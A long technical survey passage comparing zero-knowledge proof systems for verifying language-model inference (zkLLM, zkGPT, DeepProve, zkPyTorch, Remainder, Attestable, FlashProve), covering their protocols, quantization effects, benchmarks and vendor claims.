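The input was also short. Qu and colleagues do not state its length, but their counts of rounding steps match an input of 32 tokens. Sun and colleagues took 73.9 seconds to generate a proof for OPT-125M, a model about the size of GPT-2, with an input of 2,048 tokens.

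### What the proofs and the code cover

Both systems prove a single pass through the model and take the embeddings of the prompt as public input. Publishing these embeddings reveals part of the model's weights, which is a problem for a company that wants to keep them secret. zkGPT's proof ends with the output of the last block, so it does not cover computing scores for possible next tokens or choosing one. Sun and colleagues describe zkLLM's proof as covering the entire inference process, but they also give no protocol for choosing the next token.

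zkLLM's proof is interactive. In the released code, the prover and verifier run side by side in the same program. According to the README by Sun and colleagues, separating them and adding the Fiat-Shamir transform would require a systematic redesign. No one has audited the code's security. Its LLaMa-2 example works through the model one block at a time, with separate commands for normalization, attention and the feed-forward layers. It also lacks an optimization that uses the similarity of the blocks to shorten proofs and verification. The team had implemented this only for measuring individual components, with an earlier version of the code. The 803 seconds may therefore be a total of such measurements rather than the time of one continuous run. Haochen Sun has since left the field and, in *Message for the Web3/Blockchain Community Regarding zkLLM*, declines to help others with their implementations.

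zkGPT uses the Fiat-Shamir transform, so its proof is non-interactive. Its zero knowledge is less settled. The paper proves that the protocol is complete and sound, but only notes that masking polynomials could make it zero-knowledge, and gives no timing for this addition. The released code, pps-lab's *zkGPT*, supports only GPT-2, and its README recommends at least 200 GB of memory. Setting up the circuit can take minutes because the program computes the model's matrix products on a single thread, so the 21.8 seconds evidently exclude this step. pps-lab expects a GPU to make it negligible.

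To prove a reply of several hundred tokens, a provider would also have to show that each token followed from the model's scores and became part of the next input. Neither system does this, and the developers of DeepProve later criticized both for proving only part of an inference.

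## DeepProve: proving every token of a reply

DeepProve's proof starts with the tokens of the prompt and ends with the choice of the last token of the reply, including the steps that zkLLM and zkGPT left out. Lagrange Labs, a company in New York, developed it with researchers at the University of Illinois, Yale and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, including two of zkCNN's three authors. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the security conference CCS, applies it to GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 3.

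### One pass over the finished reply

A language model generates one token per pass. If each word or punctuation mark counts as a token, the prompt "The capital of France" has four. The first pass processes those four tokens and produces "is", the second processes five and produces "Paris", and the third processes six and produces a full stop. A proof that repeated these passes would have to cover 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 rows of embeddings, or 130,810 rows if the reply were 508 tokens long.

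Servers avoid this repetition by storing each token's keys and values and reading them back in later passes. But the proof would then have to show that every read returned the right values, as Jolt does for a processor's memory. Gailly and colleagues rejected both options because they required too much computation.

Their prover generates the reply in the usual way, and then proves a single pass over the prompt and the reply together. The last token of the reply can stay out of the input because nothing follows it:

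| Row | Input token | Token with the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | not checked |
| 2 | capital | not checked |
| 3 | of | not checked |
| 4 | France | must be "is" |
| 5 | is | must be "Paris" |
| 6 | Paris | must be the full stop |

This works because of the causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Row 4 therefore gets the same scores as in the first generation pass, even though "is" and "Paris" now follow it. There are now six rows instead of 15, and 511 instead of 130,810 for the long reply. Attention still compares each token with all earlier ones, so that part of the work still grows with the square of the length.

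The check also relies on greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the token with the highest score. The prover only has to show that no other token in the vocabulary scored higher than the one in the reply. If a provider changed "Paris" to "Lyon", row 5 would still hold "is" and still give "Paris" the highest score, so the check would fail. Any altered reply would fail in the same way, because the text before the first altered token is genuine and the model would still score the original token highest there.

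Lim and Yong (2026) tested this in *Seal, Then Sample* with a prover they had built for TrueOpen, a company that plans to sell verified inference. The prover is built on DeepProve's code. They changed one token of a GPT-2 reply after proving it, and the verifier rejected the reply because the new token did not have the highest score.

Many services instead draw the next token at random, favoring those with high scores. "Lyon" could then be a legitimate but unlikely answer, so the statement to be proved must also fix the random numbers. Wong, Ciampi and Sarkar (2026) do this in *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference*, their design for a blockchain that replaces Bitcoin's hash puzzles with model queries. They derive all the randomness from a seed the blockchain supplies, so the prompt and the seed together determine the output.

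Gailly and colleagues call DeepProve the first system to verify full inference efficiently. However, Wang, Lou and colleagues had posted *zkAgent* in February 2026, more than three months before the DeepProve paper appeared. *zkAgent* describes a method for proving the whole transcript of an AI agent at once, which they used to prove one run of a coding assistant in 99.74 seconds. Lagrange says it first proved a full language model in August 2025.

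### From tokens to scores

DeepProve uses sumcheck for the matrix products and LogUp-GKR for rounding and nonlinear functions. Lim and Yong's version commits to polynomials with HyperKZG, an elliptic-curve scheme that needs a trusted setup. As in zkLLM, the prover commits to the weights only once.

Attention consists of several heads that work side by side. In head h, the score between tokens i and j is the sum over k of Q(h,i,k)·K(h,j,k). For a random point (t,r,s), one sumcheck can cover all the heads:

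S(t,r,s) = Σₕ Σₖ eq(t,h)·Q(h,r,k)·K(h,s,k).

The weight eq(t,h) is needed because Q and K both depend on h, so their product alone would not be multilinear in h. Gemma 3 uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. This only changes which keys go with which queries in the proof. According to Lagrange's *Engineering Updates*, the Gemma 3 version has a "unified Einsum layer". Einsum is a general notation for sums of products like the one above, so one protocol can handle both kinds of attention and ordinary matrix products.

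Gemma 3 also encodes positions differently from GPT-2, which adds a vector for each position to the embeddings. Gemma 3's rotary position embeddings take the entries of each query and key in pairs, treat each pair as a point in the plane, and rotate it by an angle proportional to the token's position. Suppose the angle is 90° per position. The query pair (3,1) at position 2 becomes (−3,−1), and the key pair (2,5) at position 1 becomes (−5,2). Their dot product adds 15 − 2 = 13 to the score. If both tokens move one position later, the pairs become (1,−3) and (−2,−5), which again add −2 + 15 = 13. Position therefore affects the score only through the distance between the tokens. The angles are the same for every input, so both parties can compute the sines and cosines in advance, and the proof only has to cover multiplications by known numbers and the rounding.

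To normalize a row, GPT-2 subtracts the row's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which turns (1,7) into (−1,1). Gemma 3 divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. For the same row, the root mean square is √((1 + 49)/2) = 5, so the result is (0.2,1.4). In both models the squares of the results average 1, and in GPT-2 the results also add up to 0. A verifier can check these properties without computing a square root, but after rounding they hold only approximately.

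According to Lim and Yong, DeepProve's verifier therefore accepts results within an error bound, and they have not proved that all such results lead to the same tokens. As with softmax in zkLLM, a dishonest prover might be able to change which of two tokens with almost equal scores is chosen. Lim and Yong also cite a construction by Or Zamir in which small deviations within the tolerance at each layer steer a network's final result.

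### Twelve-bit numbers

The code repository for Lagrange Labs' *DeepProve* describes a version of GPT-2 that uses 12-bit integers. Its results have a cosine similarity of at least 99.6 per cent with those of the floating-point model. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and a high value does not guarantee the same reply. If the scores of three tokens change from 10, 9.9 and 2 to 9.9, 10 and 2, the similarity is above 99.99 per cent, but a different token has the highest score.

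Gailly and colleagues report no significant loss in accuracy for GPT-2 and Gemma 3. Lim and Yong had more trouble with TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. At first, their program also rounded the running totals passed between blocks to 12 bits, and the model produced nonsense. With about 24 bits for these totals, it chose the same next token as the floating-point model at about 85 per cent of 334,705 positions in a standard text dataset. Perplexity rose from 11.94 to 12.95. In a test with 16 prompts, only 31 per cent of the eight-token replies matched in full.

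A provider who wants to prove its replies would therefore have to serve the integer model. If it served the original model and ran the integer model only for the proof, the two models' replies would often differ.

### Speed and sequence length

Lagrange's repository gives these results for sequences of 512 tokens on a server with 24 CPU cores and 504 GB of memory:

| Model | Proving | Verification | Proof size | Tokens per minute |
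|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 7.6 min | 1.3 s | 10.7 MiB | 67 |
| Gemma 3 | 19 min | 4.3 s | 27 MiB | 27 |

The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters. Gemma 3 models range from 270 million to 27 billion, and Lagrange does not specify in the repository's summary which one it tested.

The paper's abstract reports higher speeds of about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, with verification in 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raises the rate to 1,855 tokens per minute. The abstract doesn't state the hardware or the sequence lengths, both of which strongly affect these rates.

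In Lim and Yong's measurements on a laptop, proving one attention section of GPT-2 took 3.35 seconds for 16 tokens and 10.05 seconds for 256. A feed-forward section took 3.94 and 7.79 seconds. Sixteen times as many tokens took only two to three times as long because much of the work depends on the weights and not on the tokens. Longer sequences therefore let the prover handle more tokens per second, at least until the quadratic part of attention dominates.

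Short requests can share this fixed work. Lim and Yong packed twelve of them into one sequence, with a mask that blocked attention between them. Proving the sequence took 181.9 seconds, compared with their estimate of 1,188 seconds for twelve separate proofs. Both figures are for spot checks that prove only a few sections of the model.

DeepProve's code cuts the model into sections to spread a proof over several machines. A model with L blocks has 2L + 3 sections, so GPT-2, with 12 blocks, has 27. The prover commits to the values at each cut, and neighboring sections share that commitment, so the output of one must be the input of the next. Each machine needs to hold only its own section. Each cut adds a commitment, which for 512 tokens of GPT-2 covers 512 × 768 = 393,216 values.

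*zkComposer* (2026) applies the same idea to zkGPT. It made proving GPT-2 up to 6.84 times faster when the sections ran in parallel, and reduced peak memory by a factor of up to 8.1 when they ran one after another.

### The comparison with zkGPT and zkLLM

Gailly and colleagues put DeepProve's speed at 20 to 60 times the state of the art. The repository, which lists lower rates for DeepProve, gives a factor of 10 to 30 and puts zkGPT at about 0.05 tokens per second. That zkGPT figure counts its entire 21.8-second proof as one token, which works out to 2.75 tokens per minute. DeepProve's 174 tokens per minute is 63 times that rate. Its 86 tokens per minute is 31 times that rate, but this compares Gemma 3 on DeepProve with GPT-2 on zkGPT.

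But zkGPT's proof evidently covers 32 rows, and Qu and colleagues also apply the causal mask. If each row counts as a token, as in DeepProve's figures, zkGPT proves 88 tokens per minute. DeepProve's lead for GPT-2 then shrinks to a factor of two at the paper's rate and disappears at the repository's rate of 67. This comparison favors zkGPT because it does not prove the embeddings or the choice of tokens, but zkGPT also had a short input, which put it at a disadvantage, and ran on 16 cores instead of 24. Most of the claimed gain therefore comes from making every row of the pass count toward the reply, and little from faster cryptography.

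The paper's criticism of zkGPT as a "partial implementation for a single token" is mostly fair, and *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* also notes that zkGPT does not address long replies. Still, the missing steps belong at the start and end of the model, and with them added, the same pass could certify up to 32 tokens.

Gailly and colleagues describe zkLLM less accurately. They write that it focuses exclusively on components such as softmax, but zkLLM also has protocols for the other layers, and its paper reports proving times for whole models. The criticism fits zkLLM's released code better, because that code proves the parts of each block separately.

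A zkLLM proof for LLaMa-2-13B takes 803 seconds and covers 2,048 tokens, so one proof could certify a whole reply if zkLLM also enforced the causal mask and proved the embeddings and token choices. Excluding the time for these additions, the rate would be about 153 tokens per minute, for a model roughly a hundred times the size of GPT-2. zkLLM ran on a GPU, however, so its speed is weak evidence about which protocol is more efficient. Other researchers have mistakenly treated each proof as covering one token. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking inference with less computation, repeats an estimate made this way, of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply plus 23 days for commitments, which the prover can in fact reuse.

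### The open-source release

Lagrange Labs (2026) released DeepProve's code on June 3, 2026, and announced that the system had generated more than 12 million proofs and verified more than 3 million inferences over the previous year. A public game called Turing Roulette accounts for much of this. According to the company, more than 500,000 players generated 3.7 million inferences, all verified. The company did not state in the announcement which models the game used or how long the replies were. At the repository's speed for 512 tokens of GPT-2, that many proofs would take more than 50 servers a year, so the game probably used shorter replies or smaller models.

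In the announcement, Lagrange also names Anduril, IBM, Lockheed Martin, Nvidia and other large companies as partners, but doesn't say whether any of them uses DeepProve in a product. Lagrange has a commercial interest in these claims. Lagrange Labs says it has raised $21.5 million from investors and launched a crypto token in July 2025.

Some of the advertised figures do not match the results for language models. Lagrange announced verification in milliseconds, but its repository lists 1.3 seconds for GPT-2 and 4.3 seconds for Gemma 3. Lagrange also claimed 671 times faster verification than earlier systems. Its documentation gives that figure for neural networks in general, with verification in under half a second, so the figure probably comes from smaller networks.

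It is also unclear whether the proofs keep weights and inputs private. Lagrange says they do, but Lim and Yong do not claim this for their version, which has no masking. They also generated the trusted setup on their own machine, which is good enough only for measuring speed.

The code supports GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2, although *DeepProve is open source*, a post by one of the developers, nikkolasg (2026), describes the Llama 2 version as "not optimized". DeepProve's original prover, which handles the model in one piece, crashed when Lim and Yong ran it on TinyLlama with a context of only eight tokens. Proving all 47 sections of the model separately worked but took 21 minutes. Lim and Yong did not publish their modified prover because the license statements in their copy of the code contradicted one another.

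## Expander, Remainder and other company provers

Lagrange released DeepProve's code, so Lim and Yong could run it and find where it failed. Other companies have released less. Polyhedra, a blockchain software company, is known in this field mainly for its figure of 150 seconds of proving per token for Llama-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on a single CPU core. It used its own compiler, zkPyTorch, which turns a neural network into a circuit, and its own GKR prover, Expander.

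### From PyTorch to a circuit

Many developers write neural networks with PyTorch, a Python library. According to Polyhedra's *zkPyTorch*, the compiler first converts the PyTorch model to ONNX, the graph format that Jolt Atlas also reads. Because the graph has no loops, the compiler can order the operations so that each one uses only earlier results.

Next, the compiler replaces floating-point numbers with integers. It uses static quantization, fixing the scale of each array in advance based on sample inputs. Suppose the samples produce values between −8 and 8. An 8-bit integer can then count steps of 1/16, and 0.7 becomes 11. But if a later input produced the value 12, it would need the integer 192, which exceeds the signed 8-bit maximum of 127. With steps of 1/8, 12 would fit as 96, but 0.7 would become 6, which represents 0.75. The calibration has to balance out-of-range values against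 rounding error. In the same stage, the compiler turns softmax and other nonlinear functions into table lookups.

Finally, it looks for an efficient circuit for each operation. For example, it treats convolution, the main operation in image recognition networks, as polynomial multiplication. Convolving (1,2) with (3,4) gives (3,10,8), the coefficients of (1 + 2X)·(3 + 4X). An FFT evaluates both polynomials at a set of points, so the convolution takes only one multiplication per point, and an inverse FFT recovers the coefficients. The FFT here is part of the computation to be proved, whereas in Plonk it is part of the proving method.

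For language models, zkPyTorch checks the prompt and the finished reply in a single pass, as DeepProve does. Polyhedra's *Data-protective Proofs for Next-Generation AI* describes the same approach for Gemma 3.

### What the 150 seconds measure

The figure of 150 seconds per token comes from Polyhedra's *Scaling Trust in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which reports 166 minutes for an inference with 65 tokens, or an average of 153 seconds per token. As with DeepProve, a single token would probably take much longer than this average, and a longer text might take less time per token.

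It is also unclear how many of the 65 tokens belonged to the model's reply. In the same post, Polyhedra describes the system as "currently optimized for single-token output verification" and lists longer replies as future work. If the model generated only one token and the rest were the prompt, proving that one token took 2.7 hours.

The Italian IT company noze examined the 2025 zkPyTorch paper, by Xie, Lu, Fang and others, in August 2026. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the paper contains a single table of results, describes no experimental setup, and doesn't measure how the time per token changes with the length of the text. noze's estimate of 41 hours for a thousand-token reply assumes that the time per token stays the same.

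The accuracy figure, 99.32 per cent, is again a cosine similarity with the original model's outputs. Polyhedra's system runs in a transparent mode by default, with zero knowledge as an option. Polyhedra does not state in its posts which mode produced the 150-second result.

Polyhedra claims a speed four orders of magnitude above any earlier result. It divides 8 billion parameters by 2.7 hours to get about 0.8 million parameters per second on one core. It compares this with a result from EZKL, a system based on Halo2, which took 237 seconds on 24 threads for a language model with 0.25 million parameters, or 44 parameters per second per thread. The ratio is more than 10,000, but the model Polyhedra used is 32,000 times larger, and larger models tend to do better on this measure, as the tests of zkLLM showed.

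zkLLM is missing from the comparison, although Polyhedra cites it in the post. It took about 0.3 seconds per token for LLaMa-2-7B, though on a GPU rather than one CPU core. Its tests also went up to 13 billion parameters, which contradicts Polyhedra's claim to be the first to reach transformers of this size.

The image recognition results are easier to interpret because each proof covers one image. For VGG-16, which has 15.2 million parameters, Polyhedra reports a proving time of 6.3 seconds in one post and about 2 seconds in another, both on one core. It lists 88 seconds for zkCNN, so the speedup is either 14-fold or about 40-fold. ResNet-101, which has 44.5 million parameters, took 23 seconds to prove.

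Polyhedra expects further gains of up to ten times from replacing its 254-bit field with Mersenne-31. It also proposes avoiding most of the proving through what it calls opportunistic proofs, which a provider generates only if someone challenges a result. A customer who challenges a long reply would still have to wait for the full proof.

The main obstacle to repeating the Llama-3 test is the compiler, zkPyTorch. Polyhedra listed the release of zkPyTorch's components as a future plan. Expander is available. The Ethereum Foundation project behind the *Benchmarks Report* timed it on SHA-256, and the company Inference Labs built its own tool for neural networks on top of it.

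### JSTprove

*JSTprove* (2025) introduces a command-line tool of the same name for machine-learning engineers without training in cryptography. The user supplies an ONNX file and an input. JSTprove then rounds the numbers to integers, generates the circuit with Polyhedra's circuit compiler and runs Expander.

Anyone can install *JSTprove* as a Python package. Its included demonstration proves LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s that recognizes handwritten digits. The supported operations also suit image classifiers. They include convolution, matrix products, ReLU, max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each patch) and batch normalization. Batch normalization only multiplies by and adds constants when the model runs, because its mean and variance come from training.

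Transformers also need square roots for normalization and exponentials for softmax. Neither is on the list, so the package can't handle a standard language model, although the title of a blog post by team member Shahabi, *GKR for LLM Inference Proving*, might suggest that it can. The post presents JSTprove together with DSperse, the company's framework for spreading proofs over several machines. It also cites Buterin's estimate that GKR can reduce proving overhead from about 100-fold to less than 15-fold. The estimate is for the protocol, and JSTprove's own overhead could be very different.

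### Remainder and decision forests

Modulus Labs, which raised $6 million in November 2023 according to CoinDesk (2023), started with a simpler kind of model, the decision forest. A decision tree asks a series of yes/no questions about an input, and a forest combines the answers of many trees. *Scaling Intelligence* (Arsenis, Cao and colleagues, March 2024) presented Remainder, a GKR prover for decision forests.

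A proof for one tree only has to cover the path the input takes. Node n leads to node 2n if its test fails and to node 2n + 1 if it passes. For example, node 1 might test whether a loan applicant's income is at least 5, and node 3 whether the debt is at least 4. An applicant with income 7 and debt 2 then goes from node 1 to node 3 to node 6. The prover supplies this path, and the circuit checks that 7 − 5 is not negative, that 2·1 + 1 = 3, that 2 − 4 is negative and that 2·3 = 6. A separate check has to confirm that these tests come from the committed tree.

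Every path goes through the same steps. The questions differ from tree to tree, but the thresholds are data and do not affect the wiring. A forest of 128 trees applied to 128 inputs therefore amounts to 16,384 copies of one small circuit, and this is where GKR does best. Label each gate by its copy u and its position z within the copy. Since a gate reads only from its own copy, the formula for a layer becomes

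Wᵢ(u,z) = Σ eq(u,t)·[add(z,b,c)·(Wᵢ₊₁(t,b) + Wᵢ₊₁(t,c)) + mult(z,b,c)·Wᵢ₊₁(t,b)·Wᵢ₊₁(t,c)],

where the sum runs over all copies t and all pairs of positions b and c. The wiring polynomials add and mult now describe a single copy. The verifier's work on them stays the same however many copies there are, and 16,384 copies only add 14 simple factors to eq(u,t). For the prover, Arsenis and colleagues adapted a method from Libra, so that its time is proportional to the total number of gates in the layer.

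They also sped up the step that merges several claims about one layer. Remainder uses a method from Thaler's 2013 paper. The prover describes the polynomial along a curve through all the claimed points, and the verifier continues with one random point on that curve. Take f(X,Y) = 3 + X − 2Y − XY from the first sumcheck example, with claims at (3,8) and (3,20). The line (3, 8 + 12t) passes through both points, and along it f equals −34 − 60t. This has degree 1 because X stays at 3. If X also changed, the term XY would raise the degree to 2, and the prover would have to compute and send one more value.

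If the evaluation points in m claims about a polynomial in n variables all have the same values in k coordinates, the prover's work falls from order m·n·2ⁿ to order m·(n − k)·2ⁿ. Arsenis and colleagues report that this improved proving time for the forest circuit by 40 to 60 per cent.

With trees of height 9 and inputs of 64 features each, proving the whole batch took just under 54 seconds, or about 0.003 seconds per tree-input pair. Proving time grew more slowly than the number of trees or inputs. The proof is non-interactive, and the prover commits only to the circuit's input layer, using a hash-based scheme called Ligero.

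Arsenis and colleagues report an overhead of 180 times relative to running the forest on a CPU. This implies that the CPU run took 0.3 seconds for the batch, or 18 microseconds per path. A 3 GHz processor completes more than 50,000 cycles in 18 microseconds, which is a lot for about nine comparisons. The overhead would be considerably higher relative to a well-optimized program.

Another Modulus Labs paper, *The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby et al., 2026), was less favorable to the company. It benchmarked several proof systems on multi-layer perceptrons, which are plain networks of matrix products and activation functions. It puts the overhead of zkCNN's approach at roughly 1,000-fold, but noze points out that the paper's example took about 0.008 seconds to run and 0.6 seconds to prove, a factor of 75.

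### Attestable

In August 2026 the Israeli startup Attestable announced $20 million in seed funding and said it had made zero-knowledge proofs practical for AI. It wants to help AI companies protect their models from theft and prove to outsiders that they follow agreed security rules. According to CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*, the company has 15 employees and had raised the money in November 2025. Globes' *SSI exec leaves to found AI startup in Tel Aviv* reports that it was valued at $71 million before it had a product.

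Attestable gave some measurements in a technical post, which noze compared with the launch announcement. The company calls them alpha results. It tested Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion parameters, on a single Nvidia H100 GPU:

| Input | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| One sequence of 16K tokens | 53 |
| Four sequences of 4K tokens | 77 |

The proofs were 4.35 to 7.92 MiB, and a CPU verified them in 157 to 648 milliseconds. Attestable did not publish total proving times or the memory required. If the rates count every input token, proving took about five minutes for the single 16K-token sequence and three and a half minutes for the four 4K-token sequences together. The difference is plausible, because attention compares four times as many pairs of tokens in the single long sequence as in the four shorter ones combined.

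The prover's limit of 16K tokens is a sixteenth of the 256K that Gemma 4 31B can handle. Attestable says it proves the nonlinear functions in floating-point arithmetic, but it rounds the inputs of all matrix products to 8-bit integers. It calls both the token limit and the rounding temporary. The rounding is dynamic, meaning that the scale depends on the actual values, so an unexpected 12 in the earlier example would lead to larger steps. The prover must also show that it chose the scale correctly. Elsewhere, Attestable says it uses floating point for almost all operations. That can only be true if it is counting kinds of operation, since matrix products account for most of the arithmetic.

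Attestable does not name its proof system or say whether it uses sumcheck, and its founders' backgrounds are compatible with more than one system. Shahar Papini, the chief technology officer, developed LogUp-GKR with Haböck, but he and another founder also worked at StarkWare, whose provers are STARKs. Attestable claims security against quantum computers, which rules out the usual elliptic-curve commitments. Hash-based commitments would fit this claim, but they work both with sumcheck and with single-variable polynomials.

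Attestable also claims 100 bits of security but has not published the field size or commitment scheme parameters needed to check this. As of August 12, noze found no public code or other material that would let outsiders repeat the tests. The speed is not implausible, since Sable's result for a model of similar size, also on one GPU, comes to 44 tokens per second.

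## FlashProve: Anthropic's proof for a 400-billion-parameter model

FlashProve runs on a single H100, like Attestable's system, but it proves a model more than ten times as large, and its code is public. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built the prototype with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The motive, according to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), is that a customer can't tell whether a routing service has substituted a cheaper model or an attacker has altered the reply.

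The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Only one earlier system, VerInf, had proved this model. 孙 (2026) reports in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, an article for the Chinese technology site Zhidx, that VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens and produced a 93.6 GB proof, which took another 17.7 hours to verify. FlashProve proves as many tokens in about nine seconds when it works on a full batch, and its proofs are 18.78 MB. VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a desktop computer with a much slower GPU, so part of the speedup is due to hardware, but the 5,000-fold reduction in proof size is not.

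### Reed–Solomon codes instead of GKR

FlashProve is an interactive oracle proof rather than a GKR prover. The prover's messages in an interactive oracle proof are long tables, and the verifier reads only a few random entries of each. FlashProve's prover records the matrix products, roundings and nonlinear functions of a run in these tables, whereas GKR avoids committing to the values between input and output. An interactive oracle proof can still use GKR for individual steps, such as lookups.

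According to *Sable*, FlashProve works modulo the 64-bit prime that Plonky2 uses. It encodes its tables with Reed–Solomon codes and hashes them into Merkle trees, much as Binius does. Proximity tests confirm that each committed table is a valid codeword with at most a few errors. Sums of products can grow much larger in a 64-bit field than in a 31-bit one before they wrap around. The team aims for 128-bit security, so the verifier must still draw its challenges from a larger extension field.

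杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*, counts about 2,000 sumchecks per inference in FlashProve but does not explain what they check. The matrix products are the obvious candidates, because the encoded tables can be used to prove the values that remain to be checked at the end of each sumcheck.

FlashProve should resist attacks by quantum computers because it relies on hash functions rather than elliptic curves. This choice also makes its proofs longer. zkLLM's proof for a 13-billion-parameter model was 188 kB, about a hundredth the size of FlashProve's.

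### A commitment with a limited life

Before serving requests, the provider encodes the weights and hashes the result, which takes about 39 minutes on one H100. Clients download about 6.5 MB once per model, then one proof per request. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that one commitment to the weights covers roughly 16 million requests. *Sable* gives the limit as 688,127 batches, or 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch.

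The limit most likely comes from zero knowledge. Every batch opens some entries of the encoded weights, so the provider has to include random numbers in the code to hide the weights. In the Binius example, the weights 3 and 1, modulo 97, were the points at positions 0 and 1 on a line, and any two other points on that line would reveal them. If the provider adds a random third point, say 7 at position 2, and extends all three along a parabola, position 3 holds 21 and position 4 holds 43.

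Position 3 alone reveals nothing, because every value there is equally likely whatever the weights are. Opening a second position does reveal something: 43 − 2·21 = 1, and for any random third point this difference equals the first weight minus twice the second. One random number therefore protects only one opened entry. A real commitment contains far more random numbers, but enough openings will still use them up.

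At the measured speed, a single H100 would take almost five years to use up a commitment, and a thousand H100s would take less than two days. The provider would then have to commit again and, presumably, show that the weights had not changed.

### Proving a mixture of experts

Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model. Some of its layers contain 128 feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small network called the router scores them for each token. The token passes through only the highest-scoring expert and one expert that all tokens share. Each token therefore uses about 17 billion of the 400 billion parameters.

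The proof also has to cover the router's choice, or a provider could run whichever expert was most convenient. As with DeepProve's choice of tokens, the proof only needs to show that no other expert scored higher. FlashProve checks the choice without revealing which expert ran, but does not hide the model's architecture.

The prover records only the experts that ran, so it avoids about 96 per cent of the multiplications that a dense model of the same size would need. This saving is per token. In a request of 1,024 tokens, each expert in a layer receives an average of eight tokens, so the request probably uses nearly all the experts. Any work that depends on the weights rather than the tokens, such as collapsing a weight matrix to a single column for a sumcheck, then has to cover most of the 400 billion parameters.

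Batching spreads this work over more tokens. With 24 requests, each expert receives an average of 192 tokens, and all the requests share the data for checking the weights against the commitment. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives the speeds from the repository's performance guide. The time for 64 requests is calculated from the speed.

| Requests per batch | Time per batch | Tokens per second |
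|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 59 s | 17.4 |
| 24 | 221–226 s | 111.2 |
| 64 | about 530 s | 123.3 |

A batch takes about 50 seconds regardless of its size, plus about seven seconds per request, judging by the difference between batches of one and 24. Even an unlimited batch would therefore reach only about 140 tokens per second. The main results use batches of 24 because, according to the performance guide, batches of 64 are unreliable on GPUs with 80 GB of memory.

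*Sable* describes a prover that handles both dense models and mixtures of experts. Per active parameter and token, FlashProve's proving time is about the same as Sable's for dense models, but a sixth to an eleventh of Sable's for a mixture of experts with 30 billion parameters. This suggests that FlashProve's advantage lies in how it handles experts, although the two systems ran on different GPUs and FlashProve's time includes zero knowledge, which Sable lacks.

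**Streaming.** Maverick's weights take up 232 GB even at four bits each, almost three times the memory of an H100. FlashProve keeps them in the server's main memory and copies them to the GPU one layer-sized segment at a time. The GPU finishes the computing and encoding for each segment, then frees the space for the next. The server needs about 290 GB of main memory but only one GPU. Copying 232 GB at 50 GB per second, a realistic rate for such a server, would take about five seconds, a small part of a 223-second batch.

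The provider answers the customer first, and separate hardware later recomputes the run from a complete record and generates the proof. As in DeepProve, the prover can then process all the tokens in one pass. But the customer might act on a tampered reply before the proof exposes it, and if an attacker has used a reply to smuggle out information, a failed check can't undo the leak.

### One token or a whole reply

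By default, a proof covers a single output token, showing that the committed model gives its highest score to the token that follows the 1,024-token window. The figure of 110 tokens per second counts the whole window, which is nearly all input. A batch of 24 certifies 24 output tokens in 223 seconds, or about one every nine seconds.

FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply. 孙 reports that this made no measurable difference to proving time and certified about 39 reply tokens per second. If the batches were the same size, that is about 360 reply tokens per window. For comparison, DeepProve certified about three tokens per second for GPT-2.

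However, the check on every token is more lenient. According to *Sable*, a token can pass without having the highest score. Some leniency is unavoidable if the provider serves the model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, because FlashProve's proof covers an integer model derived from a third party's 4-bit version of the weights. The integer model's highest-scoring token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 per cent of positions on one set of text and 9.4 per cent on another. At the lower rate, if the differences occurred independently, fewer than one in a thousand honest 100-token replies would pass a strict check of every token. A strict check of one token, the default number, would reject about one honest reply in 15.

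As with DeepProve, a provider could avoid these failures by serving the integer model itself. It is hard to tell from the mismatch rate how much worse that model's answers would be, since many of the differing tokens may be equally good. The FlashProve team ran no benchmarks on tasks such as answering questions or solving math problems.

FlashProve does not check random sampling or whether a reply is complete. If the model answered "Yes, unless you take blood thinners" and the provider delivered only "Yes", the shortened reply would pass, because every token in it is correct. FlashProve also cannot handle a prompt and reply that together exceed 1,024 tokens, which rules out most coding sessions and long documents.

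Within weeks, an independent researcher, Song (2026), objected in *FlashProve-Next* to proving an integer model at all. Song argues that a floating-point model will diverge from its integer version over long sequences and when two tokens have almost the same score, so an honest provider sometimes can't produce a proof. These failures also leak information, because whether a proof exists depends on hidden values inside the model. Someone who sent enough queries could learn about those values from the pattern of failures, even if every proof were perfectly zero-knowledge.

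Song's alternative leaves the floating-point model unchanged and checks random samples of its operations, with a tolerance for rounding. It therefore does not guarantee that the whole computation was correct. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in each category and pass every time. Lowering that limit to 10 per cent would make proving about 6.6 times slower. Song's prototype took 450 seconds of GPU time to prove a response from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so it is far from handling a model of Maverick's size.

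### The overhead

To measure the overhead, the team ran Maverick with 8-bit floating-point numbers on eight H100s, using vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. Per GPU, FlashProve took about 72 times as long to prove 24 requests as vLLM took to process them. At the highest load tested, when vLLM used its GPUs most efficiently, proving took about 94 times as long.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, writes that generating a proof takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model normally. But the baseline is only the prefill phase, in which a server processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. Writing a reply takes much more GPU time per token, because the server has to produce the tokens one after another. The overhead would therefore be lower relative to a complete request that includes a long reply.

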